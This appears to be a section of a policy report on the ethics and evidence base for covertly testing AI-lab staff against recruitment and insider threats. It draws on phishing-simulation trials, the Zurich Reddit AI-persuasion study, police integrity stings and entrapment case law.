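*Honesty in Human Subject Research* relays four purposes of debriefing: to correct false beliefs, ease distress, justify the deception and let people withdraw their data. None of these amounts to consent, because nobody can agree to a deception after it has happened. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* describes a phishing experiment on ministry staff. The next day, the experimenters told employees why they had tricked them, how they had protected their privacy and where to send questions. They also told them that anyone who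 had typed in personal details would face no consequences, a reassurance that an employer cannot give if it intends to punish people.

### Tests that deceive staff in person

Physical security tests are closer to recruitment because the tester has to talk to the people he deceives. In *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) warned that badly run tests can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, they developed two methods to reduce that harm and tried them over two years.

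Both methods send a tester to obtain a particular object, such as a laptop. In the first, the person responsible for the object, called the custodian, knows about the test, which examines surrounding defences such as locked doors and colleagues who might challenge a stranger. The second also tests the custodian's own behaviour by not telling her about the test. This gives a fuller picture of security but requires more deception and a more careful explanation afterwards.

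A lab could use the first method to learn whether staff would refuse or report a colleague who has been recruited. An engineer would agree to play a colleague recruited by a foreign service and ask teammates for files he has no reason to see. The teammates have not consented, so the lab would still owe them a debriefing. The test would not show whether the engineer himself could be recruited.

Archibald and Renaud (2019), in *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, propose a related framework for testing staff, which filters out unethical techniques before the test begins. *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* goes further, arguing that attacks on people feel personal in a way that attacks on systems do not, and that people who fall for them often feel terrible. This is a practitioner's experience rather than a measurement, but the anger at Indiana is consistent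 with it.

### The Reddit experiment

An ethics review achieves little if researchers can ignore it, as a more recent failure shows. From late 2024 to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive AI could be by using it to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The AI's personas included a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers also used a second model to guess some users' age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their past posts, and tailored the arguments to them. They did not disclose that the comments were AI-written, although the forum's rules required it.

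The researchers told the forum's moderators only after collecting their data, and the moderators told users in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had called the plan exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

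The study did not clearly meet the condition that no alternative to deception be feasible, because OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without deceiving anyone there. The study also resembled recruitment more closely than phishing does, because the researchers profiled strangers, invented sympathetic characters and tailored each appeal to its target. A testing firm could now do the same to a lab's staff at little cost, and the profiling would be the hardest part to defend.

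### Applying the conditions to four tests

The table judges each test on the assumption that staff have not agreed to it beforehand.

| Test | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | Usually passes | The risk is close to that of daily life, if the lure is mild and nobody is punished |
| Fake recruiter | A brief exchange can pass; a long one fails | Months of feigned friendship would harm the employee's welfare |
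| Offered bribe | Usually fails | Accepting it can cost the employee her job, and a debriefing cannot undo her choice |
| Simulated threat to a relative | Always fails | The APA forbids deception that causes severe distress |

**A phishing email** meets these rules most easily, because staff receive real ones anyway. The alternatives measure something different. Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues note that role-play studies, in which people know they are taking part in an experiment, also limit what researchers can infer. The email's content still matters, since a fake parcel notice is mild, while a fake hospital message about an employee's child could break the rule on distress.

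Using a fake recruiter closely resembles sending employers fictitious job applications to detect discrimination. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, one such study approved by an Oxford ethics committee, defends the deception on the grounds that no honest method overcomes the same obstacles, the topic matters to society, and the harm is minimal. A fake recruiter who sends two messages and then discloses the deception might meet all three conditions, since AI researchers regularly hear from headhunters.

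The longer an undercover tester deceives an employee, the more the test resembles real recruitment, but the more it threatens her welfare. An employee who has confided in a new friend for six months loses him at the debriefing and learns that her employer was paying him. The Common Rule's condition on identifiable data also favours reporting only totals to the lab. The lab needs names only if it wants to act against individuals, which would also threaten their welfare.

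Offering a fake bribe can satisfy the requirement of value, since it is hard to find out any other way whether somebody would take money. It fails because it harms the person who accepts. She may lose her job, and even if the lab promises not to dismiss her, she has learned something about herself that she didn't ask to know. Telling her afterward that the offer was fake doesn't change the fact that she accepted it. A lab might reduce this harm by offering a small sum for something trivial, but the result would be weak evidence of how she would respond to a large sum for model weights. Police forces justify staged bribes on other grounds, including conditions that the philosopher Seumas Miller has proposed for integrity tests.

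A simulated threat to a relative would be unacceptable however it was designed. The test works only if the employee believes the threat, and believing it would cause the severe distress that the APA prohibits. Even a debriefing an hour later would come too late, because she might already have called her family and frightened them too.

In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz described ethics and accuracy as contradictory forces in phishing research. The conflict is sharper when testing whether staff can be recruited, because the methods a lab most needs to understand often hurt people.

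### Asking staff to agree in advance

Staff who agree in advance to be tested at an unknown time give a lab only weak legal permission, but their agreement counts for more in research ethics if they are free to decline. For example, volunteers might agree to receive one or two fake approaches over the next year.

Such agreement helps most with mild tests, because the Common Rule's exemption requires an experiment to be brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone. A phishing email might qualify, but a bribe probably would not. A volunteer also cannot consent on behalf of her parents if a test involves them.

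Volunteers will be more watchful than usual, at least at first. CAIDA suggested measuring this effect instead of assuming that consent ruins a study, because people who know that researchers will observe them for the next hour will probably change their behaviour but may not keep it up for a year. A lab could randomly assign volunteers to different waiting times before the test and see whether those who wait longer respond differently. If they do, the lab would have some idea of how much watchfulness had lowered its results.

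Correcting for who volunteers is harder. People with debts, secret affairs or relatives whom a hostile state is already pressuring have good reasons to decline. Suppose 240 of a lab's 400 staff volunteer and six of them, or 2.5%, accept a fake recruiter's offer. If 10% of the 160 who didn't volunteer would also accept, the figure for all staff would be 5.5%. But the test doesn't measure how many of those 160 would accept. From its results alone, the share of all staff who would accept this offer could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the 160 would, to 41.5%, if all of them would.

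Pressuring more employees to join would raise participation but undermine their consent. Employees may fear that refusing looks suspicious, and the APA expects psychologists who study subordinates to protect them from adverse consequences if they decline. An outside firm could keep the list of volunteers without ever showing it to the lab. The opt-out that Resnik and Finn proposed would probably keep more people enrolled, because many never respond to such notices, but failing to respond is weaker evidence of agreement than signing a consent form.

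Volunteers might also mistake a real recruiter for a tester and either play along or ignore him. The lab should therefore ask staff to report every suspicious approach, even if they think it is a test. It could also describe the planned test to a few employees who will not face it and ask whether they would object. Their answers would not count as anyone else's consent, but strong objections would be a good reason to redesign the test.

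### Whether company tests are research

Legally, these rules mostly do not apply to a lab that tests its staff to protect itself rather than to do science. The eCFR text defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It also excludes intelligence and national security operations that an agency has authorised. CAIDA's post cited security consultants who said that many companies already trick their own staff with fake phishing and never tell them.

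The distinction can produce odd results. In 2014, Facebook and academic collaborators published an experiment that altered what nearly 700,000 users saw in order to influence their moods. *Choice Hygiene for "Consumer Neuroscientists"?* calls it a blatant violation of informed consent. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, had concluded that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data, although the users' experience would have been the same if Cornell had collected it.

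A stronger ethical version of the objection is that an employer has a relationship with its staff that a university researcher lacks, and may check whether they follow security rules they have accepted. A theft of model weights could also harm many people besides the company. These reasons can justify some tests without individual consent, especially tests of clear duties such as reporting a suspicious approach.

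An employer has no more justification than a university researcher for causing distress. An employee deceived by her employer is as frightened as one deceived by a professor, and she has more to lose, because the employer can dismiss her. *The Menlo Report* considers whether an activity could harm people, not just whether they formally count as research subjects.

Company testers also usually lack independent oversight. *Ethics in cybersecurity research and practice* (Macnish and van der Ham, 2020) criticises this gap in cybersecurity practice. A lab could fill it by copying the Common Rule's requirements for ethics boards. These boards must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and members cannot review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The lab's board would also need the power to stop a test, which the committee in Zurich lacked,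 and the security manager who proposed the test should not vote.

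## Evidence from simulated phishing

Simulated phishing is the one covert test that employers commonly run on their staff. An employer, or a firm it hires, sends emails that imitate a criminal's and records who clicks on the link, who types in a password and who reports the message. Large organisations send enough of these emails for researchers to run randomised trials on thousands of employees. No other covert test of staff has produced data of that quality, so these trials are the best evidence of how much such a test can reveal about employees. Several botched campaigns also show the harm it can do.

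### The trial at UC San Diego Health

One of the largest trials took place at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system with more than 19,500 employees. Over eight months in 2023, it sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten lures (stories meant to get the recipient to click). Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

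The trial tested embedded training, in which an employee who clicks on the link immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. The hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. Four groups got different versions of the page: a static or an interactive lesson, either generic or adapted to the email the employee had just fallen for. The fifth, a control group, saw only an error message. The hospital also varied the order in which people received the phishing emails, so that a run of easy ones would not be mistaken for improvement.

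Trained staff had a failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was too consistent to be due to chance, but the choice of lure affected the failure rate far more, as the click rates for six of the ten lures show.

| Lure | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
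| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Most employees spent little time on the training. Depending on the version, between 37% and 51% of visits to the page ended at once, and more than three quarters lasted less than a minute. Employees finished the lesson only 24% of the time. Those who had finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later emails than those who had not. They had chosen to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the difference, because finishing a static lesson brought no such benefit.

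The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better. Staff who had taken it within the past month failed about as often as staff who were overdue.

By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% in the first, although the trial's totals work out at only about one click for every eight emails. If all employees had been equally likely to click, somewhat over 60% would have done so at least once in that time. The actual figure is a little lower, which suggests that some people are more prone to click than others, but that whether someone clicks also depends a good deal on the lure and on luck.

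### Employees as reporters of attacks

An earlier trial had a more discouraging result for training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. From July 2019 to October 2020, 14,733 employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times in the half without training.

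A later survey suggested a possible reason. Of those who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this is only weak evidence. A plain warning at the top of the email worked much better than the training, cutting clicks by almost two thirds.

The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails, with encouraging results. Fewer than a third of the participants ever reported anything, and they reported only about 9% of the simulated emails. But they kept reporting for 15 months, and about a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if 100 people at a firm received the same phishing email, the firm could expect 8 to 25 reports, very probably including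 one in the first five minutes.

About 68% of the reports were correct, and software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department roughly 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. In the last five months of the study, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns. A company can thus get good protection even if most employees report nothing, as long as the attacker writes to many of them at once.

### Later studies and why they disagree

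Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The click rate was 10.6% among those who had watched training videos, 10.4% among those who had also done interactive exercises, and 9.8% in a control group that had not yet been trained. These differences could easily be chance, but the control group had only 462 people, too few to rule out a benefit as small as San Diego's. Their earlier poster on about 4,000 staff, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), had reported that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the larger study, the reporting rate was 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% in the control group, a difference that could also be chance.

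Some sources report much larger benefits. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees throughout 2024 at 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. According to *Research finds training can produce huge reductions in phishing success* (2025), KnowBe4, which sells such training, reported that 33.1% of employees fall for simulations before training and that a year of training cuts the figure by 86%.

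The European study describes no untrained comparison group, so its results don't show how much of the fall came from training. The emails changed over the year, many staff were away in the summer, and employees may have got used to being tested. About 70% of people who failed once never failed again, which Tóth and colleagues credit to the immediate feedback. But people failed only 5.1% of the emails, and each person received about ten. If everyone had the same 5.1% chance of failing each email and learned nothing, about 78% of those who failed at all would have failed just once.

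The San Diego figures show how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. A security manager who tested staff with the vacation-policy email in January and the password-reset email in December would have seen the failure rate fall by 94%, from 30.8% to 1.8%, even if no employee had learned anything.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour itself was about a third as large, and its margin of error included zero. Many of the studies with encouraging results took place in laboratories, where volunteers had come to read the material, while people in the San Diego study had other work to do.

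The evidence for making the training compulsory is weak too. In a follow-up study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), the Zurich group told some staff that two failures would lead to mandatory training. These staff did no better than the rest, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication that reviewed more than a dozen studies. The regular reminder that phishing exists helped more than the content of the lessons. If so, part of the benefit that vendors attribute to their courses may come from the test emails themselves. But reminders do not reliably work either. At a Norwegian hospital, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested a short message about the gap between what people believe about security and what they do. It had no clear effect on clicking, though only 66 people took part in that comparison. Of 753 other staff who received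 the same phishing email, 53% clicked.

Employers would like to know whether a person who fails twice is a lasting risk. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, used records of 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. The researchers attributed most of this gap to stable differences between people, such as the kind of job they do. They estimated that a click, together with the training page that followed it, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

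One explanation they offer is that people who click and suffer no consequences become bolder. Every clicker was sent to a training page, so the records cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking. The 20% figure is probably more useful to an employer. Four out of five people who had just failed a test passed the next one, so a single failure is weak evidence about an individual.

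### What a click rate measures

A click rate depends on the email as much as on the staff. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) publishes a method, the Phish Scale, for rating how hard an email is to recognise as phishing. The rater first counts the cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, a strange sender's address or an unusual demand to act quickly. The rater then judges how well the email's premise fits the recipient's work. An invoice, for example, fits an accountant's work better than a nurse's. The emails that are hardest to recognise have few cues and a premise that fits closely.

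NIST has shown click rates for different emails that range from 3.2% to 49.3%. According to Help Net Security's *Phish Scale*, a low click rate can create a false sense of security if the email's difficulty is not also rated. Rozema and Davis tested the scale on 12,511 employees and found that it predicted behaviour fairly well: 7.0% clicked on emails rated easy to detect, 8.7% on medium ones and 15.0% on hard ones. They noted that a firm with a target click rate of 2%, for example, could meet it by sending easy emails that look nothing like a serious attack. They also doubted that the scale would remain accurate for emails written by AI, which contain few of the mistakes that raters count.

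Another limit of the scale for a lab is that it rates an email for a whole audience, while a skilled attacker writes for one person. A message that mentions a researcher's current experiment and yesterday's meeting might closely match her work but not that of anyone else who receives it.

Even the count of clicks can be too high. Security software often opens links to check them, and this can show up in the records as an employee's click. The San Diego researchers had to remove clicks that came from Microsoft's own systems. Clicking is also only the first step towards harm. In the university data, employees clicked on 12.5% of emails, but in campaigns that asked for a password, they entered one 3% of the time.

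### When a test backfires

The lures that work best usually concern something employees care about, such as pay, leave or health. A tester who wants a realistic result therefore has reason to choose the subjects most likely to hurt people. Four employers ran tests that hurt staff in this way, and the cases became public.

In September 2020, Tribune Publishing, which owned the Chicago Tribune and the Baltimore Sun, tested staff with a simulated phishing email about bonuses of up to $10,000. The company had cut pay, put journalists on unpaid leave and closed newsrooms that year. Employees who clicked to see their bonus learned that they had failed the test. Reporters at its newspapers denounced the email on social media within hours, and the company apologised, calling it misleading and insensitive.

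In December of that year GoDaddy, which registers domain names, tested its staff with a phishing email that offered a fake $650 holiday bonus. Two days later it told about 500 of them that they had failed and would have to retake their security training. The company had reason to test its staff, since weeks earlier attackers had tricked some of them into handing over control of customers' domain names. But it had also laid off or reassigned hundreds of people during the pandemic, and on Christmas Eve it apologised for the test.

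In spring 2021, the British rail operator West Midlands Trains sent a simulated phishing email to about 2,500 employees. The email, written in the name of the managing director, thanked them for their work during the pandemic and promised a one-off payment. The rail union TSSA, which said that a worker at the company had died of Covid, called the exercise crass and demanded an apology and a real bonus. The company defended the email on the grounds that criminals use the same trick, which is true, but an employer also has to negotiate with the union after the test.

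A phishing test at the University of California, Santa Cruz, caused harm beyond the staff. In August 2024 the university sent an email falsely announcing that an employee just back from South Africa had tested positive for Ebola. Some recipients believed it, and the university had to tell the campus that there was no case. Its head of information security apologised for causing panic and conceded that the message might have undermined trust in public health announcements.

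None of the four tests needed these subjects. The San Diego trial got a failure rate above 27% with an email about the dress code. Rozema and Davis left out distressing lures, such as family emergencies, and still had emails that caught 15% of recipients. Mild subjects can cause problems too. The company in the Zurich study had to cancel one of its planned emails, which imitated a fraudster posing as the chief executive, because it confused staff.

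### Advice against punishing people who click

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises employers never to punish staff who struggle to recognise phishing emails. It reasons that people who fear reprisals will not report their mistakes promptly, if at all. UC San Diego Health likewise assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs.

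The advice rests more on the value of employees' reports than on proof that punishment fails to deter clicking. Ho and colleagues point out that in the Zurich group's follow-up study, emails that only warned staff of consequences for future failures worked as well as training. So a threat may make people a little more careful. But in the group's first study, only 6% of untrained employees who had done something dangerous, such as entering a password, reported the email afterward. A company can learn from those few reports that an attacker may already be inside, and it would lose them first if reporting meant admitting to a punishable mistake.

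Matt Linton, a security specialist at Google, proposed dropping the deception. In *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), he compared phishing tests to early fire drills, in which people were surprised and then blamed for reacting badly. He suggested instead sending an email openly labelled as a drill that asks employees to practise reporting it. Such a drill can't measure who would be fooled, but it gives employees practice in the response that the Zurich study found most useful.

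### What carries over to recruitment

Phishing tests detect momentary inattention. An employee who clicks on a fake vacation policy believes it came from her own personnel department, and she has not decided to help an outsider. An engineer recruited by a foreign service may be deceived about who is asking, but by the time he hands over confidential files, he generally knows that he is breaking his employer's trust and has had weeks to think about it. These trials do not show that people who click are more likely to take a bribe. A lab that used click rates to identify recruitable staff would mostly identify people who are busy or whose jobs involve opening a lot of email.

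Phishing and recruitment overlap at first contact. In the European study, a fake job invitation from Google fooled 4.6% of its recipients, while a fake notification from Jira, a program for tracking work, fooled 36%. Opening a job invitation is not a sign of disloyalty, but a lab could reasonably use mild emails of this kind to learn whether staff check who is writing to them before they reply.

If two emails to the same hospital staff can produce failure rates of 2% and 31%, the response rates to two recruitment scripts could differ at least as much. A stranger's offer of $1,500 for a telephone call and an old classmate's plea for help would appeal to different people for different reasons. If only 2% of a lab's staff responded to a fake recruiter, that figure would reflect the script as well as the staff. The lab would also need a large enough comparison group before it could credit a training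 course with any improvement. The San Diego researchers calculated that they needed 2,693 people in each group to detect a difference of five percentage points. The number of employees who can reach a lab's model weights is probably far smaller.

Employee reporting is less useful against recruitment and coercion than the Zurich results might suggest. Those results depend on many people receiving the same email, so that one alert employee protects the rest. When a recruiter spends a year befriending one engineer, nobody else has anything to report. An employee also risks nothing by pressing a button to report a strange email, but can risk a great deal by reporting a friend or a threat to their parents. Records of how staff handled real approaches are better evidence of whether they would report in those cases than any phishing exercise.

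The weak results for phishing training are harder to apply to recruitment. Phishing training may fail because people are hurrying through their inbox when the next phishing email arrives. An engineer who has weeks to consider an offer has time to remember a briefing, so training against recruitment could work better. It could also work worse, because an engineer who wants the money already understands the offer and doesn't need help recognizing it.

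Ho and colleagues concluded that the hospital would do better to spend its money on technical protection. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* lists two such measures, two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. Both limit what an attacker gains when somebody eventually clicks. A two-person rule for copying model weights would likewise limit what an attacker gains by recruiting an employee.

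## Evidence from staged bribes in policing and finance

Since the early 1970s, police forces have tested their own officers with fake bribes and planted cash. These integrity tests are the nearest precedent for offering an engineer a fake bribe. Unlike most people who click on a phishing email, an officer who pockets planted cash knows that taking it is wrong.

### How police stage a test

*Preventing Police Corruption* (Newham, 2003) records how Charles Campisi, head of internal affairs at the New York City Police Department (NYPD), explained the method to South African officials that year. One test followed a cluster of theft complaints around a hospital. Investigators filled a bag with a local newspaper, a half-read book, shopping coupons and some cash. An undercover officer dressed as a nurse gave it to a passing policeman, as if someone had just left it behind. The bag had to look like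 it belonged to an ordinary person. Campisi advised against handing over a "lost" wallet full of money, because most officers would guess that it was a test.

The hospital test was random: investigators chose the place and tested whichever officer came by. Targeted tests focus on an officer or group already under suspicion and are more elaborate. Campisi described one in which investigators rent a flat for several weeks, and two undercover officers pose as a married couple and stage domestic disputes until the suspect is used to being called there. On the last visit, the "wife" appears to have been assaulted and the "husband" has fled. She finds an excuse to leave the officer alone with cash and valuables while a hidden camera records him.

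New York's investigators inform prosecutors of their tests, and the prosecutors make sure undercover officers offer an opportunity for crime without enticing or coercing anyone. Under Hungary's stricter rules, a prosecutor receives a detailed plan and has two working days to decide whether to approve it, according to *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, a review by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway.

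New York officers who fail a test find out when investigators present the evidence, but those who pass are usually never told they were tested. Research ethics, by contrast, requires debriefing. The department keeps passed tests secret so that officers will suspect any encounter could be a test. When Columbia University asked officers how many tests took place each year, they generally guessed about 6,000, though the true figure was closer to 1,000.

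### What the tests found

New York began testing its police after the Knapp Commission, which investigated corruption there in the early 1970s, got better results from undercover officers than from ordinary investigation. It rebuilt its internal affairs bureau in 1993, after the Mollen Commission uncovered another scandal. New South Wales copied much of New York's model in the 1990s but used only targeted tests. London's Metropolitan Police followed in 1998, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing*. U4's review gives no results for London. Romania, Hungary and Moldova introduced their schemes between 2007 and 2014.

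Most of the figures below come from U4. The New York count for 2002 comes from *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a brief by DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on police reform. The estimate for 2003 is Campisi's.

| Programme | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, random, 1996 sample | 355, involving 762 officers | No criminal failures, 7 procedural |
| New York, targeted, 1996 sample | 45 | 12 criminal failures, 1 procedural |
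| New York, all tests, 2002 | 486 | 54 failures |
| New York, all tests, about 2003 | About 1,000 a year | 12–13 criminal failures, roughly 30–37 others |
| New South Wales, targeted, 1996–99 | 90 | 37% failed, 27% passed, the rest unresolved |
| Romania, both kinds, 2007–10 | 118, involving 136 employees | 38 employees failed (28%) |
| Romania, both kinds, 2011–13 | 206, involving 239 employees | 16% failed |
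| Hungary, about ten years to 2022 | 8,830 | 137 led to criminal or administrative proceedings |

The New South Wales tests led to 51 criminal charges, just over half against police and the rest against civilian staff and outsiders. Three officers lost their jobs and ten resigned. Romania charged 31 of the 38 people who failed its tests in the first period. Hungary's courts reached 83 final judgments, mostly in petty cases against junior officials such as border guards and traffic police.

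New York's figures are hard to reconcile. DCAF's count for 2002 gives a failure rate of 11%, while Campisi's estimate a year later gives 4% to 5%. They may have counted different kinds of failure. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) explains that the tests cover both crimes and breaches of departmental rules, so an officer can fail by committing either.

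The absence of criminal failures among 762 randomly tested officers is less reassuring than it looks because many of them were barely tested. Reviewers examined 40 of New York's random tests from 1996 and found that in 15 the officers didn't appear to notice the bait. Some never left their patrol car. Officers were alone in only 18% of random tests, compared with 67% of targeted ones, and few people steal in front of a colleague. A lab that sent fake recruiter messages would have the same difficulty, because an inattentive tester would record a pass for a researcher who never opened the message and so never refused anything.

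### Reports of bribes and the evidence for deterrence

Moldova's law on integrity testing began to apply to most public officials on 14 August 2014. Officials reported 18 bribe offers and other attempts at undue influence in the seven and a half months before that date, and 158 in the four and a half months after it. The monthly average rose from about 2.4 to 35.

Moldovan officials reported more bribe offers after testing began, and a lab would be pleased with a similar rise in reports of suspicious approaches. But it is unclear how much of the rise the tests caused, because Moldova's National Anti-Corruption Centre also ran 472 training sessions on how to respond to bribes, and some of the reported offers may have come from the testers. DCAF mentions a 58% rise in internal reports of corruption after Moldova introduced testing, but cites a source from 2013, before the testing law applied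 to anyone.

Showing that testing makes officials more honest is harder still. U4 treats the fall in Romania's failure rate, from 28% to 16%, as a possible sign of deterrence. But Romania used both random and targeted tests, and a larger share of random tests would lower the rate even if nobody's behaviour changed. None of these programmes had a comparison group of officials who knew they would not face a test.

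Campisi reported a 50% drop in complaints of serious misconduct over ten years. But documents obtained by the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, show that between 1994 and 2006, tips to the internal affairs bureau about corruption and misconduct tripled to almost 45,000 a year, while its investigations of serious misconduct fell from 2,258 to 1,057. The drop in investigations could mean that officers behaved better or that the bureau investigated less. The department's later annual reports also left out how many integrity tests it had run. New York had already been testing officers for years when the Mollen Commission found worse corruption than the Knapp Commission had.

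Some officials kept taking bribes but tried to avoid detection. Hungarian traffic police reportedly began to demand bribes from more foreign drivers, who were less likely to be undercover officers. In Moldova, officers covered the cameras in their cars before taking money from testers.

### Why reviews prefer targeted tests

In 2011 an Australian parliamentary committee considered testing federal police and customs officers. Most of the organisations that gave evidence preferred targeted tests, and the committee agreed that a programme should start with them. Targeted tests cost less overall because fewer people face them, and investigators can build the scenario around the suspected misconduct. Witnesses also expected random tests to do more damage to trust between employer and staff.

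People under suspicion ought to fail more often than people chosen at random, so the higher failure rates of targeted tests, which reviewers also cite, are weaker evidence than they seem. The New South Wales figures show that the police often suspected the right officers. They don't measure how many of the other officers would have taken a bribe, which is closer to what a lab wants to know about its staff.

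Random tests could in principle answer that question, but only if many people were tested. Even if all 762 New York officers had noticed the bait and resisted it, the true rate of dishonesty could still have been about 0.4%, or more than 200 people in a force of 55,000, the size Campisi gave. A lab has far fewer people to test, and a single recruited engineer might be enough for it to lose its model weights.

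A United Nations handbook on fighting corruption also recommends including random tests, so that a pass counts in an official's favour and doesn't hint at an earlier accusation. As a compromise, U4 suggests testing at random within high-risk units. For a lab, the high-risk group might be everyone who can copy model weights.

### Entrapment and private stings

Entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge. In US federal courts, once there is evidence that government agents induced the crime, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was predisposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), agents wrote to a Nebraska farmer for more than two years in the name of invented organisations before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government could not show that he was predisposed before agents first wrote to him. A test that imitated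 a recruiter's long cultivation of a target would invite the same objection.

California courts instead ask whether the police conduct would probably have induced a normally law-abiding person to offend. English law has no defence of entrapment, but since *R v Looseley* (2001) judges can stop a trial if the state's agents lured the defendant into the crime.

These rules exist because a state should not create crimes to punish them. An employer that tests its staff does not impose criminal punishment, and courts generally don't let a defendant plead entrapment by a private person acting without government involvement. But if the FBI asked a lab to run the test, the tester could count as a government agent, which would make the defence available.

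English courts have accepted evidence from private stings. In *R v Shannon* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of an actor who had supplied drugs to Mazher Mahmood, a newspaper reporter posing as a wealthy sheikh. But such evidence depends on the credibility of the person who gathered it. In 2014, the trial of a singer whom Mahmood had also targeted collapsed because the judge believed Mahmood had lied to the court. Mahmood later went to prison for tampering with evidence in the case.

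An employee who loses her job over a private test has no entrapment defence as such, but she can argue that the dismissal was unfair. A British employment tribunal would consider the tester's pressure when deciding whether the employer acted reasonably. Labour arbitrators in unionised American workplaces can do the same when deciding whether there was just cause. In Germany, she could point out that the test of the saleswoman's till, unlike hers, involved no persuasion.

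### The challenge to Moldova's law

Moldova's scheme has had more legal scrutiny than the others. In June 2014 four members of parliament challenged the testing of judges, and the Constitutional Court asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

The commission replied that December. According to *Newsletter no. 4* (2014) from CRJM, a Moldovan legal reform group, the commission objected that the law did not require an objective suspicion before a test and made dismissal mandatory for some failures. It also considered testers who offered a judge money under a false identity to be *agents provocateurs*, people who incite a crime in order to expose it. It held that undercover work was compatible with human rights law only if there were already grounds for suspicion, someone had formally authorised the work, and the agent did not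 instigate the offence.

Hoppe (2014), another Council of Europe adviser, was more favourable. *Integrity Testing* stressed that an official who fails under this law faces no fine or prison sentence, only a finding of not meeting the ethical requirements of the post. That is a real difference from a police sting, though losing a career is still a heavy penalty.

In April 2015 the Constitutional Court struck down much of the law. CRJM's *Newsletter no 6* (2015) reports that the court found the consequences severe enough to require the guarantees of a fair criminal trial. Testers had unlimited discretion, no judge authorised their secret recordings, and the accused could defend themselves only after being punished. According to IPN's *Constitutional Court pronounces on testing of professional integrity of judges*, the court's president said that the state could still test every official and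 that the problem was the method and the institution in charge.

Parliament amended the law in 2016, and a case about a test under the new version reached the European Court of Human Rights. In May 2019 an undercover tester cut down a tree so that Ivan Cavca, who ran a local office of the environmental inspectorate, would come to investigate. The tester offered him gifts, but Cavca refused them and fined him. When the tester came to his office with proof of payment, Cavca said he also had to confiscate the chainsaw. According to the government, the two then went outside, the tester asked whether Cavca needed the saw, and Cavca said yes and showed him which car to leave it in. The inspectorate dismissed Cavca.

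The European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Case of Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025) is probably the most useful for anyone planning such tests. The court held that an integrity test is not in itself entrapment. Authorities may test officials without individual suspicion, but they must first prove a risk of corruption in the group they test. Strong procedural guarantees must also cover the test's planning, execution and evaluation.

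Cavca won on that last point. A judge had decided, without hearing him, that he had failed the test. He could not appeal that decision, and the courts that later reviewed his dismissal never addressed his entrapment claim. The Strasbourg court did not decide whether the tester had gone too far.

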